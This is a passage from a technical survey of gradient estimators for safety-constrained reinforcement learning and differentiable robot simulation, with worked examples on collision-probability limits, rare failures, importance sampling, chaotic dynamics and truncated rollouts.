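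In several dimensions the boundary is a surface, and the missing term is an integral over it. Ren and Fu (2025), in *Generalizing the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Method Through a Push-Out Leibniz Integration Approach*, explain this with a picture of a region that moves slightly as θ changes. The overlap between the old and new regions cancels, leaving a thin strip whose width is the speed of the boundary times dθ. A theorem by Liu and Hong, which Feng and Liu (2016) use in *Conditional Monte Carlo*, leads to a form that suits simulation better. Let m be a run's safety margin, such as its smallest distance from any obstacle, and call the run unsafe when m ≤ 0. Then

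∇P(m ≤ 0) = −(density of m at 0) × E[∇m | m = 0].

A differentiable simulator can compute ∇m, the rate at which a run's margin changes. But the density, which measures how many runs only just touch the boundary, cannot be computed from the derivatives of a single run because it depends on the whole population of runs.

The boundary term also appears when the cost is smooth but the dynamics are discontinuous. Suppose the robot in the running example rolls off a ledge if it passes 0 and then slides 3 units further, and the cost is its final position. The expected cost is θ + 3P(x ≥ 0), with gradient 1 + 3 × 0.103 = 1.31. The pathwise estimate is exactly 1 in every run, which is 24% too low.

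### Two conditions for unbiasedness

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, give separate conditions for the two estimators in a multi-step control problem. They add Gaussian noise to every action, and they assume that the policy is continuously differentiable and that the physics and the costs grow no faster than a polynomial. They prove in their first lemma that the score-function estimator is then unbiased, even if the physics and the costs are discontinuous.

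The second lemma covers the pathwise estimator and adds two requirements. The physics must be locally Lipschitz, which rules out jumps, and the costs must be continuously differentiable. The requirement on costs is stricter than necessary, since it excludes costs with a kink, such as max(0, x).

In both lemmas, the noise makes the expected cost smooth even where individual costs jump. Without randomness, the constraint value in the running example would itself be a step function, with no useful gradient to estimate.

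Their counterexample for the pathwise method is the Heaviside function, H(t), which is 1 for t ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The cost H(θ + w) is the one from the running example. Physicists often write the derivative of H as a Dirac delta, an infinitely tall, infinitely narrow spike with area 1, and integrating that spike against p gives the correct gradient. Suh and colleagues point out that sampling can't reproduce this integral. A random w lands exactly on the spike with probability zero, so the average of any number of sampled derivatives is 0.

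### The running example solved

The earlier figure of 0.103 for the true gradient comes from the normal density at 1.645:

exp(−1.645²/2)/√(2π) = 0.2585 × 0.3989 = 0.103.

The pathwise estimator returns 0 on every sample.

The score-function estimate is w when w ≥ 1.645 and 0 otherwise. Writing φ for the standard normal density, its mean is

∫ w φ(w) dw, over w > 1.645, = φ(1.645) = 0.103,

and its mean square, from integration by parts, is

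1.645 × φ(1.645) + P(w > 1.645) = 0.170 + 0.050 = 0.220.

Subtracting 0.103² leaves a variance of 0.209, so the standard deviation is 0.457. A standard error equal to 10% of the true gradient requires (0.457/0.0103)², or about 1,970, samples.

The measure-valued estimate compares the costs at θ + R and θ − R′, where R and R′ are Rayleigh-distributed, and multiplies the difference by 0.399. The second point always lies on the safe side, so its cost is 0. The first is unsafe when R ≥ 1.645, which has probability exp(−1.645²/2) = 0.2585. The mean is 0.399 × 0.2585 = 0.103, and the standard deviation is

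0.399 × √(0.2585 × 0.7415) = 0.175.

The same calculation as before gives about 287 pairs, or 574 evaluations of the cost.

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation | Evaluations for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 0 | 0 | No number suffices |
| Score-function | 0.103 | 0.457 | 1,970 |
| Score-function, best constant baseline | 0.103 | 0.401 | 1,510 |
| Measure-valued | 0.103 | 0.175 | 574 |

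A baseline helps less here than with the quadratic cost, because the yes-or-no cost is already 0 in 95% of runs. The measure-valued method does better because about 25% of its pairs include an unsafe point, compared with 5% of ordinary samples.

Because of the pathwise error, an algorithm can miss an increase in risk. Suppose it evaluates moving the aim 0.1 units closer to the boundary. Using the correct slope, it would predict that the share of unsafe runs will rise from 5% to 6.0%, close to the actual figure of 6.1%. It would predict no change if it used the pathwise slope, however far it moved the aim.

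### Empirical bias

Designers of simulators often replace a jump with a steep but continuous change, which makes the pathwise estimator unbiased in theory. In the running example, a ramp of width ν would replace the step, with the cost rising linearly from 0 at x = −ν/2 to 1 at x = ν/2. The pathwise estimate is then 1/ν if x lands on the ramp and 0 otherwise.

For small ν, the probability of landing on the ramp is about 0.103ν. The mean is therefore 0.103ν × 1/ν = 0.103, as it should be. But when ν = 0.001, only about one sample in 9,700 lands on the ramp, and that sample returns 1,000. In a batch of 1,000 samples there are three possibilities:

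- With probability 90.2%, every sample misses and the estimate is 0.
- With probability 9.3%, one sample hits and the estimate is 1.0, almost ten times the true value.
- With probability 0.5%, two or more samples hit and the estimate is at least 2.0.

No batch of this size can produce an estimate close to 0.103. The estimates are correct on average because rare, large overestimates balance frequent zeros. A standard error of 10% requires about 100 hits, so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ν.

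| Ramp width ν | Chance that a sample hits the ramp | Chance that 1,000 samples all miss | Samples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | Almost 0 | 810 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.003% | 9,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.10% | 36% | 97,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.010% | 90% | 970,000 |

The score-function estimator needs about 1,970 samples at the three smaller widths, since it uses the height of the cost and never its slope.

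Suh and colleagues call this problem empirical bias and define it formally. A random estimate z has (β, Δ, S)-empirical bias if there is an event 𝓔 such that

P(𝓔) ≥ 1 − β,

‖E[z | 𝓔] − E[z]‖ ≥ Δ,

‖z − E[z | 𝓔]‖ ≤ S whenever 𝓔 occurs.

Under this definition, the event 𝓔 nearly always happens, and when it does, the estimates are wrong by at least Δ on average and all lie within S of their average. This is most worrying when β and S are small and Δ is large. In the ramp example with a single sample, 𝓔 is the event that the sample misses the ramp, with β = 0.103ν, Δ = 0.103 and S = 0.

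The true variance does show the problem. Suh and colleagues prove that it is at least Δ₀²/β, where Δ₀ is the larger of 0 and (1 − β)Δ − β‖E[z]‖. With ν = 0.001 this bound is about 103, almost exactly the true variance of one sample. But an algorithm has to estimate the variance from the same batch it uses to estimate the gradient. In 90% of batches, every sample misses the ramp and the measured variance is exactly 0. When one sample hits the ramp, the gradient estimate is 1.0 with a measured standard error of 1.0, so the measured uncertainty is large only in batches that overestimate the gradient.

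Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, found the same pattern with a steep S-shaped curve instead of a ramp. The pathwise estimator is unbiased in this case, so its measured variance should match its squared error, but in small batches the measured variance was much too low. An algorithm that favours the estimator with the lower measured variance would therefore favour the pathwise estimate when it is least reliable.

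The costs themselves contain a clue that the slopes lack. For a smooth cost f and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the Poincaré inequality states that

Var(f) ≤ σ² E[f′²].

In the running example, about 50 of 1,000 runs are unsafe, so the measured variance of the cost is about 0.0475. The mean squared slope should then be at least 0.0475, but every measured slope is 0. Onoda and colleagues similarly compare the spread of the costs with the spread of the gradients to decide when to distrust the pathwise estimate.

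Simulators use such ramps to model friction, for example. In the standard model, the friction force reverses abruptly when an object reverses its sliding direction, so many simulators spread the reversal over a narrow range of speeds. A narrower range is more realistic, but Suh and colleagues show that it also worsens the empirical bias.

### Smooth surrogate costs

The simplest fix is to make the ramp wide enough that samples often land on it. This replaces the safety cost with a smooth surrogate, whose gradient the pathwise estimator estimates accurately. Fries (2018) observes in *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)* that this substitution amounts to a local finite difference. With a ramp of width ν, the estimate is the fraction of samples within ν/2 of the boundary, divided by ν, so it measures the density near the boundary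 instead of at it.

The choice of ν therefore trades bias against variance. In the running example, the surrogate's gradient is 0.110 when ν = 1, about 7% above the true 0.103. With 1,000 samples, the combined error from bias and variance is typically about 12%, compared with 14% for the score-function estimator without a baseline. Increasing the number of samples does not reduce the wide ramp's bias.

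A surrogate also changes the constraint. At θ = −1.645, the expected cost under the ramp of width 1 is 5.7%, although only 5% of runs are unsafe. An algorithm that held the surrogate at 5% would settle at θ = −1.71, where 4.3% of runs are unsafe. Here the error makes the policy safer than required, but a symmetric ramp does not guarantee this, because it also assigns a cost below 1 to unsafe runs just past the boundary.

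A surrogate that is never below the original cost does provide a guarantee. For example, max(0, 1 + x) starts to rise one unit before the boundary and reaches 1 at x = 0, so holding its expected value at 5% ensures that at most 5% of runs are unsafe. In the running example, however, the robot would have to aim 2.26 units short, where only 1.2% of runs are unsafe, so it would give up reward that the original limit allows.

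An algorithm can avoid part of this problem by using the surrogate only for the gradient and updating the multiplier with the original cost. Training can then settle only where the original limit holds. The surrogate still determines which parameters the algorithm changes to reduce the harm, so in a problem with many parameters the final policy may give up more reward than necessary.

Smoothing the random choices carries the same risk as smoothing the cost. *Stochastic optimisation method for estimating large deviations* (2026) estimates the probabilities of rare averages of coin flips. When its method replaced the flips with a continuous approximation to make them differentiable, the results had significant errors, partly because the approximation changed the average being studied.

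### Averaging over the jump before differentiating

Conditional Monte Carlo keeps the original constraint. It divides the randomness into two parts, simulates one and calculates the average cost over the other with a formula. That average is often smooth in θ even though the cost jumps, so the pathwise method can differentiate it. Gong and Ho took this approach in 1987, and simulation researchers call it smoothed perturbation analysis.

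In the running example, split the disturbance into two independent normal parts, w = u + v, each with variance 1/2. Simulate u and average over v. The probability that the run is unsafe, given u, is

P(v ≥ −θ − u) = Φ(√2(θ + u)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its derivative with respect to θ is √2 φ(√2(θ + u)), which is positive for every u. Each sample now carries some information about the boundary, and the estimator is unbiased for the original gradient. Its standard deviation is 0.140, so about 185 samples give a 10% error, compared with 1,970 for the score-function method.

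For each problem, an analyst must work out by hand which part to average over. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) names this as the method's main limitation. Feng and Liu give the maximum of several random quantities as a hard case. This case matters for safety because a run that must never enter a forbidden zone is unsafe exactly when its deepest intrusion, the maximum over all steps, is positive.

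Feng and Liu solve this with a change of variables. They describe a random sequence by its shape and overall scale, fix the shape and integrate over the scale. The yes-or-no condition then becomes a limit on the scale, and the integral varies smoothly with that limit. The method works for functions such as maxima, minima and weighted sums, if the joint density of the sequence is available, at least conditionally on some other variables.

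The new method was tested on financial options with discontinuous payoffs, using 100,000 simulated price histories of 100 dates each to estimate the sensitivity of the option's value to the starting price. For an option that pays a fixed sum if the final price exceeds a threshold, the score-function estimate had a relative error of 5.6%, while ordinary conditioning and the new method both had 0.8%. When the payment depended on the average price instead, the errors were 3.3% for the score-function method, 6.3% for ordinary conditioning and 0.6% for the new method, which shows that conditioning with a poor split can be less accurate than not conditioning.

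Unlike prices in these models, a robot's positions after several collisions usually don't have known densities. Conditioning is therefore most practical when the last random disturbance before the boundary has a simple effect on the safety margin.

The same idea can also handle jumps caused by a program's random choices. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* replaces a small chance of a unit jump with a small, certain change equal to the average change. This makes ordinary differentiation possible but introduces bias when later steps are nonlinear. In one test, which cubed a random count, the bias was below 0.5%.

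### Generalised likelihood-ratio estimators

The score-function method does not apply directly when θ is a structural parameter, meaning that it appears only inside the cost or the physics. This happens, for example, when a deterministic controller acts on a robot and all the noise comes from outside. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2018) developed the generalised likelihood-ratio method for such problems in *A New Unbiased Stochastic Derivative Estimator for Discontinuous Sample Performances*.

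One random number is enough to show how it works. Let the cost be f(g(w,θ)), where f may jump but g is smooth, and let p be the density of w. Treat f as smooth for the moment. Changing θ and changing w both move g, so a derivative in θ is equivalent to a rescaled derivative in w:

∂f(g)/∂θ = s · ∂f(g)/∂w, with s = (∂g/∂θ)/(∂g/∂w).

Integration by parts then moves the derivative off f and onto the density:

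∫ s p (∂f(g)/∂w) dw = [f(g) s p] − ∫ f(g) ∂(s p)/∂w dw.

The right-hand side contains no derivative of f, so a limiting argument extends the formula to costs that jump. The term in square brackets is the difference between the values at the two ends of the range of w, and it vanishes for Gaussian noise. In the running example g = θ + w, so s = 1, and the remaining term averages w over all runs, counting safe runs as 0, which is again the score-function estimator.

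The term in square brackets matters when the noise density does not fall to zero at the edge of its range. Peng and colleagues' original method required the density to fall to zero there. *Generalized likelihood ratio method for stochastic models with uniform random numbers* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement for simulations driven by uniform random numbers, and Ren and Fu derived the bracketed term more generally.

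Ren and Fu tested their formula on P(X < θ), where X is exponentially distributed with rate θ, so θ affects both the threshold and the density. At θ = 0.8, the true derivative is 0.844. With 2,500 samples, their estimator gave 0.842 with a standard error of 0.003. An alternative that first rescaled X to remove θ from the threshold gave 0.853 with a standard error of 0.019. Their estimator did well because its edge term is a known constant here. With many random inputs, that term becomes an integral over a surface and can require extra simulations.

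The method also needs the simulator's second derivatives, because the formula differentiates s, which already contains first derivatives. Ren and Fu's proof requires g to be twice continuously differentiable and, in several dimensions, to have an invertible matrix of derivatives almost everywhere. The method therefore allows jumps in the cost but not in the physics. When a policy already adds noise to its actions, the ordinary score-function method is simpler and allows jumps in both.

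### Gradients for limits on probability and tail risk

For a limit on the probability that a run is ever unsafe, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived what they describe as the first explicit gradient in reinforcement learning:

∇P(safe at every step) = E[G Σ ∇log π(action | state; θ)],

where G is 1 if the whole run is safe and 0 otherwise. This is the score-function formula with one flag for the entire run. An ordinary policy gradient can weight each action by the rewards that come after it. Here an early violation makes the whole run unsafe, so every action's weight depends on the earlier steps as well as the later ones.

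An estimator that scores safe runs gets no update from a run unless it is safe throughout, so learning is slow when the initial policy is usually unsafe. Once the policy is usually safe, scoring unsafe runs is more efficient. In the running example, the safe-run estimator has a variance of 0.770 and needs about 7,240 samples for a 10% error, while the unsafe-run estimator needs 1,970. Apart from the sign, the two estimators have the same mean and differ only by a constant baseline.

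In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) replaced the yes-or-no flag for whether the rest of the run stays safe with the predicted probability that it will. A run then contributes to the gradient until its first violation. They proved that this reduces the variance of the weights, but they acknowledge that the proof leaves out the scores that the weights multiply. In practice, a critic makes the prediction, which can introduce bias.

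*Subdifferential characterization of probability functions under Gaussian distribution* (2017) gives a more accurate method for problems where the noise is Gaussian and the physics is simple. The method treats a Gaussian vector as a random direction multiplied by an independent random length. For each sampled direction, it finds the length at which the run becomes unsafe and looks up the probability of staying below that length. This probability usually changes smoothly with θ, and the method is a form of conditional Monte Carlo. The running example has only two directions, left and right, so evaluating both gives the gradient exactly.

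*Numerical solution of an optimal control problem* (2023) shows that the lengths already found for the probability can be reused to compute the gradient, which saves most of the extra work. But the method depends on a well-behaved boundary. For example, the proofs in *Infinite-dimensional spherical-radial decomposition for probabilistic functions* (2026) assume safety conditions that are linear in the noise, which is rarely true of a collision sequence.

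Tail-risk limits involve a threshold too, but it causes less trouble. For a cost C and the worst fraction q of runs, the conditional value at risk is the minimum over v of

v + E[max(0, C − v)]/q.

The minimising v is the value at risk, the cost at which the worst fraction begins. Because v is already at its best value, a small change in it has no first-order effect, and the gradient needs only the direct effect of θ. This gives a score-function form and a pathwise form:

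∇CVaR = E[max(0, C − v) ∇log p]/q,

∇CVaR = E[∇C, counted only when C ≥ v]/q.

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) developed an estimator of the first form and used it to train a risk-sensitive Tetris player. The second form comes from Hong and Liu (2009). *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies their result to policies and estimates v by sorting the sampled costs. Both forms use only the worst runs, so with q = 5%, about 50 runs in a batch of 1,000 are useful. Both also need an estimate of v, which *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) updates alongside the policy and the multiplier.

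The pathwise form works for graded costs because max(0, C − v) has a kink at v but no jump. It doesn't help with a yes-or-no cost. If 5% of runs are unsafe and the limit applies to the worst 10%, then v = 0 and the conditional value at risk is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. Its true gradient in the running example is 0.103/0.10 = 1.03, but the pathwise estimate is still 0.

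## Variance under rare failures, long horizons and unstable dynamics

The score-function and measure-valued estimators are unbiased on a collision flag, but they can still fail without warning in small batches. In the running example, 5% of runs are unsafe, so a batch of 10 runs contains no unsafe run with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Every cost in such a batch is 0, so the score-function estimate without a baseline and its measured variance are both exactly 0, as with the pathwise estimator. Subtracting the batch's average cost as a baseline changes nothing, because that average is also 0. Another 32% of batches contain exactly one unsafe run, and their estimates average 0.21, about twice the true slope. Larger batches fix this problem, but they don't remove the pathwise bias. The batch size needed depends on how rare the failures are, how long the runs last and, for pathwise estimates,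 how unstable the physics is.

### Rare failures

Suppose the robot aims 3.09 units short of the boundary instead of 1.645, so that only one run in 1,000 is unsafe. The true slope is now the height of the normal curve at 3.09, or 0.00337. By the same formula as before, the mean square of the score-function estimate is 3.09 × 0.00337 + 0.001 = 0.0114. Its standard deviation is about 0.107, or 32 times the slope, so reducing the standard error to 10% of the slope takes about 100,000 runs.

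For the measure-valued estimator, the point on the far side is unsafe with probability exp(−3.09²/2) = 0.0084, about eight times the failure rate of ordinary runs. The estimator needs about 11,700 pairs.

| Failure rate | True slope | Score-function runs for 10% error | Measure-valued pairs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.103 | 1,970 | 287 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00337 | 100,000 | 11,700 |
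| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000448 | 10 million | 890,000 |

In each row, the score-function estimator needs about 100 unsafe runs. Rare failures are just as much of a problem for the pathwise estimator, even where it is unbiased. With the graded cost max(0, x), its estimate from a single run is 1 if the run is unsafe and 0 otherwise, so at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 it needs 99,900 runs.

Failure rates this low occur in robotics. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.00036 for a policy controlling the Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100.

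### Importance sampling

The standard remedy is to simulate failures more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution q, the proposal, and multiplies each result by the ratio of the two densities:

E[f(x) ∇log p(x)] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) f(x) ∇log p(x)].

The estimate stays unbiased as long as q can produce every unsafe run that p can. In the running example with one failure in 1,000, if the proposal q centres the disturbance at 3.09 instead of 0, about half of the runs are unsafe, each with a small weight, and 10% accuracy takes about 320 runs instead of 100,000. Importance sampling doesn't help the pathwise estimator on a yes-or-no cost, because the gradient from each run is zero and reweighting doesn't change that.

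*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a proposal distribution that would estimate a failure probability with zero variance. It draws only failures, in proportion to their original likelihood, but writing down its density requires already knowing the failure probability. Practical algorithms approximate this distribution from the failures they have found. The survey notes that they need many failures, which makes it hard to start when failures are rare. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes a "cold start" in which ordinary sampling finds almost no failures and learning stalls. Its method therefore first builds a proposal that overlaps with the set of rare events and only then refines it.

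Sampling from a poor proposal can be worse than sampling from p directly. The statistician Art Owen, quoted in the paper on Gaussian mixtures, called importance sampling "the hardest variance reduction method to use well". If the proposal in the running example has a standard deviation below about 0.71, the variance is infinite, because disturbances far past the boundary are rarer under q than under p and their weights grow without limit. A proposal can also miss a whole type of failure. If it produces head-on collisions but almost no side-on ones, most batches will omit the side-on ones and the measured variance will look fine. This is another case of empirical bias.

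Long runs increase the variance further because the weight of a run is a product of one ratio per step. Suppose the proposal shifts each of 100 independent Gaussian disturbances by only 0.3 standard deviations. The weights still average 1, but their mean square is exp(100 × 0.3²), or about 8,100, so a few runs dominate the estimate. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe that earlier adaptive methods scaled poorly to long horizons in sequential systems. They let the proposal depend on the current state, so it can shift disturbances strongly only where that is likely to cause a failure, and they combine several proposals to cover different kinds of failure.

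Defensive importance sampling limits the weights by mixing some of the original distribution p into the proposal q. If 10% of runs come from p, no weight can exceed 10. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) uses this to drop the assumption, needed in earlier convergence proofs, that the weights have bounded variance. The limit of 10 applies when the algorithm chooses between p and q once per run. If it chooses again at every step, each step's ratio is at most 10, but the run's weight is the product of these ratios and can be enormous.

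Other fixes accept some bias. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) truncates large weights in one version of its method and, in another, uses a weighted estimator that is biased in finite batches but converges to the right answer. Truncation doesn't always reduce variance much. In an illustrative experiment in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), importance weights made better use of the samples but greatly increased the variance of score-function gradients. Clipping the weights prevented catastrophic instability but didn't reduce the variance substantially. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) instead chooses the data-collecting policy to minimise the variance of the gradient, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

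### Long horizons

The score-function estimator multiplies a run's cost by a sum of scores, one per step. Each score has mean zero given the history before its action, so scores from different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the same parameter θ sets the mean of every action and the noise has standard deviation σ, the sum over T steps has variance T/σ².

The original running example shows the effect on the gradient if the robot makes T moves, each with mean θ and its own standard normal disturbance, and only the last move determines where it stops. The failure rate is still 5% and the true slope 0.103. The earlier scores are independent of the cost, yet each adds 0.05 to the variance of the estimate, because it multiplies the cost in the 5% of runs that are unsafe. With 100 moves, the variance is 5.2 instead of 0.21, and the number of runs needed for 10% accuracy rises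 from 1,970 to about 48,500. A constant baseline of 0.05 removes only about 5% of the added noise. Dropping the irrelevant scores would require knowing which moves matter, and in a real run an early action may well cause a late collision.

Suh and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for the score-function estimator:

variance ≤ B_V² B_π² Hn / (Nσ²),

where B_V is the largest possible cost of a run, B_π bounds the derivative of the policy, H is the horizon, n is the number of noise components per step and N is the number of runs. For a yes-or-no cost, B_V is 1 and the bound grows in proportion to H. If the cost is a total over all steps, B_V grows with H as well, and the bound grows as H³. The bound doesn't involve the derivatives of the physics, which will matter for unstable systems.

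The measure-valued estimator compares two branches at each step and adds up the differences. If the branches use independent random numbers, each comparison adds noise even when the step is irrelevant. The variances in the extended example are as follows.

| Moves | Score-function | Measure-valued, independent branches | Measure-valued, coupled branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
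| 100 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 0.031 |

A measure-valued estimate here needs a pair of branches for every move, so it takes more computation than one score-function run.

### Coupling the two branches

The last column of the table relies on coupling. After the two branches split, they use common random numbers. The comparison ends once they reach the same state, because from then on their futures are identical and their costs cancel. In the extended example, the branches rejoin immediately after every move except the last, so the irrelevant moves contribute exactly zero.

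*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad, 2018) applies this idea to constraint gradients in systems with finitely many states. At each step of a run, the method introduces a "phantom", a copy that takes a different action from the same state, and adds up the difference in cost only until the run and its phantom meet. For costs averaged over n steps, the paper reports that the variance stays bounded as n grows, whereas the score-function variance grows in proportion to n. In a two-state test, a tenfold longer batch raised the score-function variance about tenfold.

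The algorithm also avoids simulating the phantoms. It waits until the actual system returns to a phantom's starting state and takes that phantom's action, then uses the costs it observes from there. This suits systems that can't be reset to an earlier state, but it introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The advantage is largest when the algorithm learns from one continuous run. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad say that the score-function method works extremely well when every update uses fresh, independent runs.

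Coupling fails if the branches take too long to meet. In the version without simulation, the wait grows without limit as the probability of the phantom's action approaches zero, so the convergence proof excludes policies that almost never take some action. In physical systems, positions and speeds are continuous, so common random numbers may bring two branches close together without ever making them equal. A better scheme draws the two next states jointly, so that they coincide as often as their distributions allow. *A finite difference method for estimating second order parameter sensitivities* (2012) found a similar advantage in simulated chemical reactions. Paths that shared reactions and often rejoined stayed closer together than paths that shared only random numbers, and the variance was consistently lower.

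For long-run averages, the precise requirement is that the probability of two copies not having met after t steps shrinks geometrically with t (Wang and Rhee, 2024, *Unbiased Derivative Estimation for Stationary Mean of Parameterized Markov chains*). The copies take longer to meet when the effect of the starting state fades slowly, which raised the variance of Wang and Rhee's first estimator. They improved it by combining scores over several steps before each comparison. On a slowly mixing queue, the improved estimator was about as efficient as a pathwise estimator. Their method needs only the density of each transition and its derivative, and does not have to decompose that derivative as the general phantom method does.

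Some branches never meet. If a robot falls off a ledge in one branch but not in the other, the costs may differ until the end of the run. In a chaotic system, even a tiny difference between the branches grows until the common random numbers no longer keep them together, and coupling then has little advantage over independent branches.

### Unstable dynamics

Instability hurts the pathwise estimator most. The effect of an early state on a late one is a product of Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that describe how each new state depends on the previous one:

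ds_T/ds₀ = J_T J_{T−1} ⋯ J₁.

If each step multiplies a small difference by 1.1, the difference is about 13,800 times larger after 100 steps. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, and early actions have almost no effect on the gradient.

A large derivative can be correct and have zero variance. In a linear system that multiplies its state by 1.1 at every step, the derivative of the final state with respect to the initial state is about 13,800 after 100 steps, in every run. The variance can become very large when a system stretches differences but also folds them back, so that its state stays within a limited range. One example is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step and is reflected back from 1 whenever it would go past. After 20 steps, its derivative with respect to the starting point is either +1,048,576 or −1,048,576, depending on how often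 it was reflected. If the starting point is Gaussian with mean θ and standard deviation 0.1, the expected final value is close to 0.5 whatever θ is, so the true gradient is close to 0. The pathwise estimator is unbiased because the final value is continuous in the starting point, but its variance is about 10¹². The variance of the score-function estimator is at most 100 for any number of steps.

*PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) found this pattern in a standard control problem, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. Earlier researchers had blamed local minima for the failure of pathwise training there. Parmas and colleagues fixed the random numbers, moved the policy's parameters along a straight line and measured the gradient along it. The pathwise estimate behaved well at one end of the line, but its variance was about 400,000 times larger at the other, where an accurate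 estimate would have taken some 400 million simulated runs. Finite differences with a large gap and the score function indicated that the expected cost was smooth at both ends, and the score-function estimates were accurate with a few hundred runs. Parmas and colleagues named the problem "the curse of chaos" and noted that limiting the size of each update doesn't solve it, because both the size and the direction of the estimated gradient become essentially random.

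In these experiments, the score-function estimator was less reliable when there was little noise. With one of the two cost functions, it learned the task in 96% of attempts at the standard noise level, but in only 57% when the noise variance σ² was a hundred times smaller. This is because the estimator's variance has σ² in its denominator. With so little noise, the runs barely differ, so they provide little information about which way to move the parameters.

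In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The cost looked smooth after averaging over the policy's random choices, yet the variance of its pathwise gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. This growth depended on the policy. With an ordinary random initial network, many eigenvalues of the Jacobians were larger than 1 and the gradients exploded. Multiplying the network's initial weights by 0.01 kept the eigenvalues close to 1 and prevented the explosion. An algorithm may therefore start with good pathwise gradients and lose them as training changes the policy.

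Later work supports the same explanation. When Suh and colleagues simulated a double pendulum, a chaotic system, the pathwise variance overtook the score-function variance as the horizon grew. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that gradients must diverge in a recurrent neural network (one that feeds its state back into itself) if that state settles into chaotic motion.

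### Truncated rollouts

The usual remedy is to stop differentiating before the product grows too large. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, developed the best-known version, Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC). It divides a run into short windows and replaces everything after a window with the prediction of a critic, or learned value function, V. With costs in place of rewards, the policy minimises

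c₀ + γc₁ + … + γ^(h−1)c_(h−1) + γ^h V(s_h),

where h is the length of the window and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later costs. The algorithm differentiates through the physics inside the window and through V at its end. The next window starts from the state where the last one stopped, but no derivative passes between them.

Xu and colleagues found that the full gradient for a humanoid robot over a 1,000-step run had a norm above one million. SHAC used windows of 32 steps. If the growth factor is 1.1 per step, the shorter window cuts the largest product of these factors from about 10⁴¹ to 21. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) says this method "largely solved" the problems of exploding gradients and empirical bias. However, truncation replaces part of the variance with a bias that depends on V.

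If V had the right slope everywhere, each window would correctly account for the later effects of its actions. But training usually fits V to values alone, and a function can have accurate values but inaccurate slopes. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(100s) to V changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 1. Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier (2025), in *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar network to match derivatives from the simulator as well as values. On a one-dimensional problem with a known solution, this cut the mean squared error of the slope from 0.43 to 0.02. On Ant, early learning was faster and smoother, but the final rewards were about the same.

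The length of the window matters too. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) bounds the sampling error of the pathwise gradient by a quantity that grows as B^(h−1), where h is the window length and B is the largest stretching factor of the physics. This favours short windows. But when Georgiev and colleagues varied the window in SHAC on Ant, the reward peaked at about 28 steps, close to the length of the robot's stride. Their own algorithm adapts the window to avoid stiff contact. Metz and colleagues had tried plain truncation, without a value function, on runs of 400 steps. Ant learned to lunge forward and stop with short windows, learned nothing useful with long ones, and walked only within a narrow range in between. Clipping the gradients did not work at any setting they tried.

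With a yes-or-no safety cost, the truncated gradient omits an action's effect on collisions inside the window, because every cost there has a slope of 0. It can include the effect on later collisions, because V predicts an average over many possible futures, which can vary smoothly. A longer window therefore omits more of the collision risk, while a shorter one relies more on V, which must learn which states are dangerous from however few collisions have occurred in training.

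## Tests on small problems and standard control tasks

On a small enough problem, researchers can calculate the true gradient and measure each estimator's error against it. But such problems leave out much of what makes safe training difficult: contact, large networks and a safety limit that restricts the policy. Standard control tasks add some of these, but the true gradient is unknown, so researchers can only compare how well the trained policies perform.

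### A process with two states and three actions

Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad tested their phantom method, which compares a run with a copy that took a different action, on a system with two states. In each state the policy chooses among three actions, which earn rewards of 50, 200 and 10 in one state and 3, 500 and 0 in the other. The policy has six parameters, one for its preference for each action in each state, and the gradient measures how the long-run average reward changes with each parameter. The same formulas give a constraint gradient if a safety cost replaces the reward.

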